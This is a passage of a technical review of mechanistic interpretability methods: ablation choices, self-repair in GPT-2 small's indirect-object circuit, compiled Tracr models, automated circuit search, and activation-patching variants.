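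Whether nodes or edges were ablated made a large difference to the score. Wang and colleagues had found the circuit edge by edge but tested it by ablating nodes, which leaves every connection between two circuit heads in place, even those outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated these extra connections as well, the score rose, and at the specified token positions the median was well over 100 per cent. This is not a better result, because a score above 100 per cent means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does, presumably because the extra connections had on balance reduced the preference for that name.

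In other models, leaving the additional connections in place can make a circuit look much better than it is. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept all outgoing connections of a circuit's components than when they kept only the selected ones.

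Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at all token positions also lowered the score. For mean ablation, the score rose steadily with the number of three-name prompts in the average. Wang and colleagues had used about seven of these prompts per template.

The earlier example of a head that outputs a single number helps explain the effect of the reference set. If the replacement is an average over n random prompts, the expected squared error is v + v/n, where v is the variance of the head's output. With n = 1 this is 2v, the error of resample ablation. With n = 7 it is 1.14v, and for large n it approaches v, the error of mean ablation. An average over a few prompts still depends on the particular names in them, so it adds some of the noise that resampling adds.

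The score divides the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, so averaging before dividing can give a different result from averaging afterwards. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they divided first. Dividing first also gives great weight to prompts on which the full model's logit difference is close to zero. If it is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, that prompt scores 10,000 per cent.

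Scores varied widely between single prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points and a few outliers reaching tens of thousands of per cent. The average of 87 per cent therefore combines prompts on which the circuit falls short with others on which it overshoots, a kind of cancellation that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned about. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which the circuit failed consistently on certain harmless inputs.

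Part of the variation follows name order, with BABA prompts scoring higher than ABBA prompts. Later work suggests this is because the circuit itself varies with name order. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. For each head that attends to a token, their method searches for a small set of signals from earlier components that, if removed, would make the head's attention drop below a threshold. In GPT-2 small, these circuits fall into groups that depend strongly on name order, and heads receive different signals in different groups. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar but rougher split by name order, and a separate group for prompts that mention three people.

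A single circuit for all IOI prompts may therefore average over at least two mechanisms. The evidence for this is the difference in signals. A difference in structure would not be enough, because the circuits found by Bayat Makou and colleagues also differed in structure depending on how common the words in the prompts were, yet connections found with common words worked for rare words and vice versa.

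The replacement value had its largest effect on another circuit, described by Nanda and colleagues in 2023, which Pythia 2.8B uses to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues ablated everything outside this circuit, its accuracy was 0 per cent under resample ablation, far lower than under mean ablation. Guessing would give 33 per cent, roughly what the model scores when all of it is mean-ablated. The corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport, so resampling inserts evidence for a wrong answer. The circuit could therefore hold information about the right sport and still score zero. The result also doesn't refute Nanda and colleagues, who set out to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find the full circuit.

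### Whether the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly determines the task. Zero ablation removes the information that the sentence calls for a name, so a circuit must include the components that supply it to pass the test. Mean ablation over three-name prompts keeps that information, so the circuit needs only the components that choose between the names. The ablation method also matters in small compiled models whose workings are known exactly, where one connection belongs to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

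A commenter in an online discussion of these results replied that the right ablation is clear once the question is stated clearly. To find what would reproduce a behaviour from scratch, the commenter would use zero ablation. To find how the model behaves when a component has its typical range of outputs, they would resample many times and average the results. Mean ablation is then only an approximation that takes less computation, and it can be a poor one, as in the earlier example of a head whose output is squared.

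The two positions are close, since Miller and colleagues also advise researchers to decide first which task they expect the circuit to perform. The research question also has to specify the reference set used for the average. Mean ablation with an average over ordinary web text would remove most of the expectation of a name, much as zero ablation does. But some differences in the scores do not reflect different questions. An average over seven prompts is a noisier estimate of the same mean than an average over hundreds, and a circuit specified by its edges should be tested on its edges.

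### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, although they had expected the model to fail at the task. Path patching in the ablated model showed that other heads were now raising the right name's logit. Wang and colleagues called the eight strongest of these that had no other role "backup name movers". The negative name movers also lowered the right name's logit less, and head 10.7 even began to raise it. Wang and colleagues guessed that this compensation was caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

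This compensation, known as self-repair, makes ablation understate what a head does. If a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference and later heads add 1.8 more when it is ablated, the logit difference falls by only 0.2. A head that adds 0.2 and has no backup gets the same score. Patching only the direct path to the logits distinguishes the two heads because it freezes the later heads, giving 2.0 for the first and 0.2 for the second. Wang and colleagues relied on this method to find the name movers. In the isolated circuit, ablating head 9.6 after the other two name movers raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

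*The Hydra Effect* (2023), which found such compensation beyond GPT-2 small, describes two ways an ablation can have no effect. Let the output be x + f, where x comes from the ablated component and f from a later one. In erasure, f always equals −x, so x never reaches the output. In self-repair, f is zero while x is intact and supplies the missing value when x is gone. The ablated component contributes to the normal output only in self-repair.

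Self-repair also occurs in heads other than the name movers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for single heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the model's training text. The study resample-ablated each head and calculated self-repair as the difference between the resulting change in the logit and the change in the head's own direct effect. Self-repair partly compensated for ablating many heads in the later layers, but a small, noticeable drop in the logit remained. Single-head ablation therefore understates the contribution of these heads but can still detect it.

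According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), the negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, together explain 39 per cent of the repair in the IOI circuit. Head 10.7 lowers the logit of a token that earlier layers already predict. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the head has less to suppress. The same study found that the backup heads work by a different mechanism.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose that no head has to switch on after an ablation. They used 300 pairs of IOI prompts with the two names exchanged and moved the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps from their values on one prompt to their values on the other. The position on this scale is λ, with +1 for the original prompt, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the other prompt. At each step they measured how much each later head contributed to the logit difference,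 and fitted a line:

contribution = own + γ · λ

Here "own" is what the head contributes when the name movers are at the midpoint, and γ is how strongly it responds to them. Seven of the ten circuit heads in layers 10 and 11 fitted such a line, and γ was negative for all seven. So the more strongly the name movers favour the right name, the less these heads help it or the more they oppose it. For 10.7, γ was −0.89, seven times as large as for any other head. Moving the name movers from their normal output to the midpoint raises the contribution of 10.7 by 0.89. On this account, the opposition is already present in the normal run, and ablating the name movers reduces it.

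The account fits head 10.7 well. It is less clear how much it explains about the backup heads, whose slopes are between −0.02 and −0.13 where they fit the line. Ahmad and colleagues tested the line on held-out steps that lay between the steps they had used to fit it. The test therefore shows that the response is smooth, but does not rule out a slight curve.

On the same scale, mean ablation puts both name movers near λ = 0 on average, halfway between the two names. But it puts head 9.6 outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40 per cent of the prompt pairs, and head 9.9 for 8 per cent. This happens when the head's outputs on the two prompts are nearly the same, because even a mean close to both outputs can then be several times further from them than they are from each other. On these prompts the ablation inserts a value more extreme than either prompt produces, and the fitted line no longer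 holds.

### How few heads carry the answer

Later experiments confirmed the name movers but differ on how many heads are enough. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) restored the output of one head at a time at the last token position. The three heads with the largest effect were again 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, and 9.9 alone recovered 102 per cent of the lost logit difference. Restoring 10.7 had a strong negative effect, as expected of a negative name mover, although Munigety calls it a backup head.

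He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts in which different names were repeated. In each test they ran one prompt, replaced the chosen heads' outputs at the last position with those from the other prompt, and counted how often the model switched to the other prompt's answer. The smallest subset that succeeded on more than 90 per cent of prompt pairs had three heads. Munigety's figure is an average, which can reach 100 per cent when some prompts overshoot and others fall short, so the two results need not conflict.

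The three-head result is also compatible with a circuit of 26 heads. He and colleagues left the rest of the model running, so earlier heads could still work out which name was repeated, and the three heads only had to carry the answer. Wang and colleagues ablated the heads outside their circuit, so the circuit had to do the whole task.

The number of heads also depends on the training run. He and colleagues repeated the test on five models with the same architecture as GPT-2 small that differed from one another only in random seed. Two heads were enough in each of them, although all six models, including GPT-2 small, solved between 98.9 and 99.8 per cent of the prompts. Ten training runs of Pythia-160m varied more: one head was enough in two runs, two heads in four and three heads in three. In the remaining run, the smallest set the researchers found had five heads.

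Such counts need many prompts, because a small estimation error can move a set of heads across the 90 per cent threshold. When the best set was actually half a percentage point below the threshold, estimates from 100 prompts still put at least one set above it 38 per cent of the time. With 2,000 prompts, this happened 16 per cent of the time.

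## Compiled transformers whose circuits are known in advance

No one knows for certain which circuit GPT-2 small uses to identify indirect objects, so when two ablation methods disagree about it, researchers cannot check which is right. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) makes such a check possible for much smaller models. It presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. The transformer needs no training, and researchers can tell from the program which components and connections the transformer uses.

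### From program to weights

Researchers write Tracr programs in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to parts of a transformer. Each variable holds one value per token position. An elementwise instruction computes a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP layer does. A select instruction compares all pairs of positions and determines which positions each one reads from, and an aggregate instruction averages a variable over those positions. A select and an aggregate together correspond to one attention head.

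The X-Proportion program outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x", counting the current one. It has three instructions:

| Instruction | Result for "x a c x" | Component |
|---|---|---|
| Mark every "x" with 1 and everything else with 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | MLP layer |
| Let each position read from itself and all earlier positions | An attention pattern | Attention head |
| Average the marks over those positions | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | The same head |

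Tracr represents the program as a graph with one node per instruction and lists every value each variable could take. It translates each node into an MLP block or an attention head, then assigns these to layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on. Every variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream. Finally, Tracr assembles the weight matrices. It multiplies the attention scores by 100 so that the selected positions share nearly all the attention equally, which makes the head average over those positions. The X-Proportion model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions: 12 for the input (the character, its position and a constant), one for the marks and one for the result.

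### An edge that carries only position

The model has two layers with one head each, but the program needs only the MLP in layer 0 and the head in layer 1. (The other head and MLP are there because every layer must have both, and they do nothing.) This leaves four edges:

- From the input to the MLP, carrying the characters
- From the MLP to the head, carrying the marks
- From the input to the head, carrying the positions
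- From the head to the output, carrying the shares

The head uses the positions only to decide where to attend. If a researcher zeroes the edge that carries them, all attention scores become equal and the head averages the marks over the whole text, including the start marker that Tracr places in front. For "x a c x" the output would then be 2/5 at every position. All four answers are wrong, the first by the most (2/5 instead of 1), so under zero ablation the edge belongs to the circuit.

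Resample ablation gives the opposite result. If the edge carries the encoding of "a x x c" instead, the characters are different, but the head reads only positions from this edge, and the third position has the same code in every text. The output doesn't change, so the edge does not belong to the circuit. In the notation used earlier, everything the head reads from this edge is part of the constant m, and d(x) is zero, so mean ablation would also leave the output unchanged.

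Miller and colleagues conclude that researchers must decide whether working out positions is part of the task. The same question comes up in language models, where a previous-token head relies on information about token positions. Patching between two prompts of equal length would not reveal the connection that supplies this information.

### Three search algorithms

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) tested three circuit-search algorithms on X-Proportion and a second Tracr model, which reverses lists. The algorithms compare a model's normal activations with replacement values, which can be zeros or activations from corrupted inputs. For the Tracr models, a corrupted input was another input from the same set.

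Their own algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), starts with every edge in the circuit and works backward from the output. At each component it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces what the edge carries and removes the edge for good if

D(circuit without the edge) − D(circuit with the edge) < τ

Here D is the distance between the full model's output and the circuit's, usually the KL divergence, and τ is a threshold the researcher chooses. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. Removed edges keep their replacement values, so the result of each test depends on which edges ACDC has already removed.

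Subnetwork Probing (SP) gives each component a weight between 0 and 1 that blends its normal output with the replacement value. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together to keep D low while pushing as many weights as possible to 0. SP then rounds each weight to 0 or 1.

Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) adapts the method that Michel and colleagues used in 2019. It estimates the effect of a replacement from the slope of the measure F, without carrying the replacement out:

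importance = average of |(a(x) − a(x′)) · ∂F/∂a(x)|

For zero ablation, the term a(x′) is zero. HISP then keeps the k components with the highest scores. SP and HISP select components, and Conmy and colleagues counted every edge between two selected components as part of the circuit.

To score an algorithm, they ran it at many settings and plotted the share of correct edges it found against the share of incorrect edges it included. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect search. They drew the curve pessimistically, as steps instead of sloping lines. Suppose the correct circuit has four edges, and a search finds three of them without including any incorrect edges, but adds the fourth only when it accepts every edge in the model. The curve then stays at 3/4 until the end, and the area is 0.75.

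### Zeros against corrupted values

The table shows the areas for the two compiled models and for three circuits that researchers had found by hand in trained models. In the Docstring task, a four-layer model fills in variable names in a Python function's documentation. In Greater-Than, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17.

| Task | ACDC, corrupted | ACDC, zero | SP, corrupted | SP, zero |
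|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Proportion (compiled) | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.829 |
| Reverse (compiled) | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.193 | 0.801 |
| Docstring (trained) | 0.982 | 0.906 | 0.937 | 0.428 |
| Greater-Than (trained) | 0.853 | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| IOI (trained) | 0.869 | 0.539 | 0.823 | 0.486 |

Replacing activations with zeros worked better than using corrupted values on both compiled models, where ACDC recovered the expected circuit perfectly, and worse on all three trained models. In one Docstring comparison at the same threshold, ACDC kept 177 edges with zeros and 98 with corrupted values, yet the larger circuit was much further from the full model (a KL divergence of 3.35 against 0.67). HISP's scores with the two replacement methods are identical to three decimals on four of the five tasks, which is odd because its formula includes the replacement value.

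Conmy and colleagues also tested the algorithms on induction in a two-layer attention-only model, without a known circuit to check the results against. They measured how closely circuits of each size matched the full model's predictions. All three algorithms generally came closer with zeros than with corrupted values. The researchers found this hard to explain, since zeros should do more damage. They suggested that zeros may be especially disruptive to components that work against the task, such as the negative name movers in the IOI circuit.

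As a control, the researchers shuffled the trained model's weights, which destroyed its ability to perform induction, and then searched the shuffled model for circuits that reproduced the original model's predictions. With zero ablation, SP and HISP still improved the match. A close match under zero ablation is therefore weak evidence that these two algorithms have found a mechanism the model uses.

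Miller and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the compiled models. The answer key contained the edges that the program needs under zero ablation, including the one that carries only position, but the searches used corrupted values instead of zeros. A search therefore lost points for leaving out the position edge, even though that edge was unnecessary with corrupted values. Reversing a list depends even more on position, because each token's new place depends only on its original position and the length of the list. This may be why the scores for Reverse were so low.

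Miller and colleagues repeated the test with a key containing only the edges needed under resample ablation. They also changed SP and HISP to score edges directly, because selecting components cannot exclude an unimportant edge between two important ones. All three algorithms then recovered both circuits perfectly, but still fell short on the original key.

This explanation may not fully account for the low scores in the original runs. Conmy and colleagues had noticed that their search missed components that depend only on position, so they report that they randomised the position codes in the corrupted inputs. This should have let the search detect the position edge, but ACDC still scored only 0.679 on X-Proportion.

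The results on trained models are consistent with the idea that the key and the search have to use similar replacement values. The researchers who found those three circuits by hand used activations from other prompts, so their circuits should agree better with a search that does the same. That agreement doesn't make corrupted values better in general, because the table doesn't show whether a replacement value does well on its own merits or because it resembles the one used to make the key.

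### When more than one circuit is right

Neither Tracr program has backup components. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model that does, in which two heads each output 1 and an MLP combines their outputs x and y:

output = 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y)

The output is 1 if either head is active and 0 if neither is, so zeroing one head changes nothing. ACDC therefore removed the first head it tested and kept the other, which had become essential. A small change in either head leaves the output at 1, so the slope is zero and HISP found neither. SP found one head and some unnecessary components. The searches and the answer key all used zeros, so the errors came from testing components one at a time or relying on slopes. Single-head ablation has the same problem with the backup name movers in GPT-2 small.

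Searching one component at a time can also leave too much in the circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its output is 1 if an odd number of its six components output 1:

| Component | Output |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, otherwise 0 |
| v₆ | 0 |

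The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the network outputs x₂. v₁ alone would be enough to compute x₂, but a search that starts from the full network can remove only v₆, because removing any one of the other five components leaves a term uncancelled or loses x₂. The pair v₂ and v₄ also computes x₂, though neither does so alone. The circuit may therefore not be unique, even when the replacement value is fixed and the network is fully known.

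### Guarantees over a range of replacement values

Zero ablation and mean ablation each test a circuit at one set of replacement values. Hadad and colleagues ask whether a circuit matches the model for every replacement value in a continuous range. For an image x, they consider all images z that differ from x by at most ε in any pixel. The circuit runs on x, while the components outside it can take any values that some such z would produce. The circuit passes if its output always stays within a tolerance δ of the full model's output on x.

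No finite number of samples can establish this, so they use a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output. They join two copies of the network. One runs on z and passes the activations of the non-circuit components to the other, which runs on x. The verifier then bounds the difference between the circuit's output and the full model's. A search that removes components one at a time, checking this bound before each removal, produces a circuit that is certain to pass.

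None of the four networks in the experiments is a transformer. Three classify images of handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB), respectively, and the fourth helps steer a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). For most networks, the researchers searched for about 100 circuits, each for a set of three images, and then checked whether circuits found with zeros or means would pass the test.

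| Network | Components | Pass after zero ablation | Pass after mean ablation | Average size of certified circuit | Average time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 58.0% | 55.7% | 17.0 | 715 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 38.0% | 40.5% | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.4 | 176 s |

Certified circuits pass in every case and are about as large as the others, but each takes between 3 and 90 minutes to find, compared with less than a second for an ordinary search. Zeros and means each did better on two networks, and most differences are about as large as the standard errors of 4 to 6 percentage points, so neither was clearly better. The CIFAR-10 figures leave out the 31 per cent of checks that the verifier could not finish in time. Even the certified circuits keep an average of 66 of 72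 filters on that network, so they simplify it very little.

The pass rates depend heavily on the chosen range, ε, which is 0.01 for MNIST in the table. At 0.005, 87 per cent of the circuits found with zero ablation and 93 per cent of those found with mean ablation pass. At 0.05, only 1.2 per cent of each kind pass, and certified circuits grow to 23 neurons.

With a small ε, the components outside the circuit still carry nearly all their information about the image, so the certificate only limits how much small changes in them can affect the output. It does not show that the circuit would work with activations from a different image, which resample ablation tests. If ε were 0, every replacement value would equal the original activation, and even an empty circuit would reproduce the model exactly. In a related experiment, the search once returned an empty circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026)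 addresses the separate problem of guaranteeing that a circuit remains stable when the dataset used in the search changes.

### From compiled models to language models

Lindner and colleagues regard compiled models as a minimum test for interpretability methods and warn that results on them need not generalise. Their models are unusually easy to interpret because each variable has its own dimensions, while trained models probably reuse dimensions for several features. Tracr also omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most language models apply before each layer. Its programs cannot raise or lower a token's probability by degrees, which the heads in the IOI circuit can do.

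These differences matter most for zero ablation. In a Tracr model, zero is an ordinary value that usually means "absent". For example, the dimension for "x" is 0 wherever the character is something else. In a language model, zeroing a head may also remove a constant part of its output that later layers need. Zero ablation's perfect scores on compiled models are therefore no reason to prefer it for GPT-2. The position edge case does carry over to language models, because it follows from what the replacements preserve, regardless of how the model got its weights.

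Lindner and colleagues also tried to make their models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The X-Proportion model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed model that sorts numbers stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs differed from the original's, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The compiled model stored each number's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, whereas the compressed model seemed to store it as a single quantity. Although training changed only the projection, the original program was no longer a reliable guide to how the compressed model worked.

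For trained models, the only reference circuits are those that researchers have worked out by hand. The IOI reference circuit that Conmy and colleagues used has 1,041 edges, and they expect such circuits to include some unnecessary edges and omit some important ones. In one run on this task, ACDC selected nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified, but missed the negative name movers. With a much lower threshold it found these too, along with heads such as 9.2 and 11.11 that are not in the reference circuit. Without a known program to check against, it is unclear whether the extra heads are errors in the search or omissions from the reference circuit.

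## Noise, swapped inputs, means and optimised constants compared

Researchers can measure how much the replacement value matters without knowing a language model's true circuit, by keeping the model and task fixed and changing only that value. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways of making the corrupted prompt for a restoring experiment. One adds random noise to the tokens that decide the answer, as Meng and colleagues did in causal tracing. The other swaps those tokens for related ones, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". In both cases, researchers restore clean activations to find which ones bring back the answer "Paris".

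A swapped prompt is ordinary text with its own answer, here "Rome", whereas a noised prompt contains vectors that match no token and has no definite answer.

### Noise against a swapped name

Zhang and Nanda tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, on 145 pairs of prompts, and the model answered 49 per cent of them correctly. They restored MLP outputs at the last token of the subject, in windows of five neighbouring layers. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, the pattern that led Meng and colleagues to place factual recall in the early-middle MLP layers. With swapped subjects, the peak hardly stood out. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swaps. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, swaps gave the sharper peak.

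Restoring several layers together also raised the peak. With noise, the peaks for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the summed effects of restoring the same layers one by one. The choice of measure changed which token seemed to matter more. With swaps, the last subject token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the smaller effect when measured by logit difference.

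The second comparison used indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the swap changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. The noise is added to the same token. Zhang and Nanda restored each head's output in turn, averaged the effect over 500 prompts, and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect. The table covers 13 of the 26 heads in the known circuit and shows how many of those 13 they found.

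| Type of head | Heads | Swap, logit difference | Noise, logit difference | Swap, probability | Noise, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Duplicate token | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Induction | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative name movers | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Every head found belongs to the circuit, but no combination of method and measure found more than 8 of the 13. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first mentions of both names instead of the second "John", almost every combination found all three name movers, including those missed before. The choice of token therefore affected whether the name movers were found more than the choice between noise and swaps did.

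Patching with swapped inputs missed negative name mover 11.10 when effects were measured by probability, because the probability had too little room to fall. After the swap, the original answer has an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a head can lower it by at most 0.03. To be counted, a head had to lower it by 0.027, to 0.003, but restoring 11.10 lowered it by only 0.022. Noise leaves the answer at 0.13, so the probability can fall further. When three unrelated names replace the originals, the probability starts at 0.0005 and neither negative name mover can be found using probability, though both can still be found using logit difference.

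### Whether noise disrupts the model

Under noise, duplicate token head 0.10 appeared to hurt performance when measured by probability or KL divergence, although Wang and colleagues had good evidence that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occurred in training, so its parts stop working normally. Head 0.10 is in the first layer and takes the noised embedding directly as input, and its usual attention from the second "John" to the first largely disappeared.

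On clean prompts, the name movers give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Swapping the inputs keeps this pattern but exchanges the two names. Under noise, the heads give 0.26 of their attention to one name and 0.21 to the other. This nearly even split is weak evidence of disruption, because it would also be expected from heads that work properly but lack the information about which name is repeated.

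A restoring experiment gives better evidence. The S-inhibition heads supply that information, so putting back their clean values should repair the name movers. Doing so recovered 104 per cent of the lost logit difference after a swap, but only 49 per cent after noise. Something else in the noised run was interfering, and Zhang and Nanda suggest that the noise also reaches the name movers by other routes.

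They recommend swapping in a matching token wherever one exists and using noise only where none does. They call their evidence tentative and do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. The experiments tested only the restoring direction, on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

### The best possible constant

Swaps need a matched prompt for every input, and for many behaviours nobody knows how to write one. Li and Janson therefore looked for a replacement value that works on any task and does as little unnecessary damage as possible. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest expected loss. The loss here is the KL divergence between the ablated model's prediction and the full model's. For a constant r, let

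G(r) = average loss over inputs x from D when r replaces a(x)

The optimal constant a\* is the value of r that minimises G(r). There is no formula for a\*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

No replacement that is independent of the input can do better on average. The proof takes two lines. Let R be any such replacement, fixed or random:

1. Knowing that R = r says nothing about x, so the expected loss given R = r is G(r), and G(r) ≥ G(a\*).
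2. Averaging over R gives an expected loss of E[G(R)] ≥ G(a\*).

This covers zero, mean and resample ablation, but not replacing the output with the one from a paired prompt z, because z depends on x. Knowing that a(z) = r narrows down the possible inputs x, and the average loss over those inputs can be lower than G(r), so the first line does not hold.

The model from the earlier two-head example, which only passes a number on, shows when a pair does better. There the optimal constant is the mean, and the expected squared error is v, the variance of the head's output. If the outputs on x and z have the same mean and variance and a correlation of ρ, the error from inserting a(z) is

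E[(a(x) − a(z))²] = 2v(1 − ρ)

With no correlation this is 2v, the error of resample ablation. It falls below v when the correlation exceeds one half, and is 0.2v when the correlation is 0.9. The pair does less damage because it preserves more of the head's information.

The mean is the best constant in that model because the later computation is linear and the loss is the squared error. In the earlier variant where a later layer squares an output of +3 or −3, mean ablation gives an error of 81, while the optimal constants, +3 and −3, both give zero error.

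### Missing information and misleading information

According to Li and Janson, replacing a component's value can hurt a model by deleting information it needs or by inserting information that misleads later layers, which they call spoofing. Suppose a model receives two inputs equally often, assigns probability 1 to the correct answer for each, and depends on a single component to tell them apart. If the model loses that information and splits its prediction evenly, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the component's value is instead replaced with its value from the other input, the model assigns probability 1 to the wrong answer and the loss is infinite.

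All replacements that are independent of the input delete the same information, so Li and Janson attribute any damage they do beyond that of the optimal constant to spoofing. The optimal constant can still mislead when a component always carries strong and exact information, because there may be no value that later layers treat as "unknown".

They measured six replacements on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, applying each to all 144 heads and 12 MLP layers one at a time. The paired prompts contained three unrelated names. The middle column converts their median ratios into multiples of the loss under optimal ablation. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components matched the ranking from the paired prompts.

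| Replacement | Loss for the median component, as a multiple of optimal ablation | Rank correlation with paired prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 | 0.590 |
| Resample | 5.6 | 0.828 |
| Mean over three-name prompts | 3.2 | 0.833 |
| Mean over task prompts | 3.0 | 0.825 |
| Output on a paired prompt | 1.1 | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 1 | 0.907 |

For the median component, eight ninths of the loss under zero ablation can be avoided without giving the model any information about the prompt. Resampling causes nearly twice as much loss as mean ablation, close to the ratio of 2v to v in the simple model. But the two methods rank the components about equally well by this standard, so resampling is less of a disadvantage than the raw losses suggest when a study only needs a ranking.

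The rank correlations in the table show that the two methods designed to avoid feeding the model misleading values largely agree, and that zero ablation is the outlier. They do not prove that the optimal constant is the most accurate method because, as Li and Janson point out, the standard of comparison is itself a replacement that leaves part of the information in place.

The same pattern appeared when they ablated everything outside a circuit. They used a new gradient-based method to search for circuits separately under each type of ablation. At 1,000 edges, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 32 per cent lower loss than the best under paired prompts, 62 per cent lower than under mean ablation and 88 per cent lower than under resampling. Paired prompts delete less information than the optimal constant, so their higher loss must come from misleading values.

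Optimal ablation also made the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand look better. The best circuit of the same size had only 29 per cent less loss than the hand-made one under optimal ablation, while circuits with fewer edges had 84 to 85 per cent less under the other methods. Li and Janson count this in their method's favour, arguing that people who studied the model closely probably found the important parts. Their argument depends on the quality of the hand-made circuit, which is known to be incomplete.

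A more serious objection to treating lower loss as a sign of a better method is that the optimised constant, like a mean over task prompts, can supply whatever all the prompts have in common, such as that a name should come next, so the circuit no longer has to. Li and Janson also concede that the constants may activate a mechanism the model did not previously use for the task. They think this unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many idle mechanisms. The backup name movers are a reason to doubt this, since GPT-2 small evidently keeps some redundancy.

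### Causal tracing with a constant in place of noise

An optimised constant can also replace the noise in causal tracing. Li and Janson replaced the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2 XL with such a constant, training the constant on 60 per cent of the facts and testing it on the rest. The correct answer's average probability was 30.6 per cent on clean prompts, 12.3 per cent with noise and 8.7 per cent with the constant.

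They then restored attention layers at the last token of the prompt, five at a time. With the optimised constant, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability, while the most that any window recovered with noise was 20.2 per cent. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7 per cent with the constant and 7.0 per cent with noise, so the constant separated important layers from unimportant ones more sharply. Attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8 per cent when restored alone.

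Part of the sharpness comes from the training objective, which rewards constants that let the restored component recover the answer. The result doesn't contradict the flatter results Zhang and Nanda got from swapping inputs, because they restored MLP layers at the subject and measured a different part of the recall.

### Where the choice matters little

Zero and mean ablation can lead to very different models. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) pruned GPT-2 small to the parts it needs for predicting the third letter of an acronym, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CE". Their search works like ACDC, but removes whole components instead of edges. With zero ablation, they could remove only about 20 per cent of the non-embedding parameters before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation,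 they removed 33 per cent and kept 100 per cent accuracy, leaving only two attention heads and all the MLP layers.

García-Carrasco and colleagues explain that zeros are more likely than means to put later components into unfamiliar states. Their means came from acronym prompts, so they keep what all such prompts share. That helps to make a small model, because each mean requires storing only one vector, but it is a limitation for explaining the original model. An earlier study by the same group found eight heads in the acronym circuit, most of which were absent from the reduced model.

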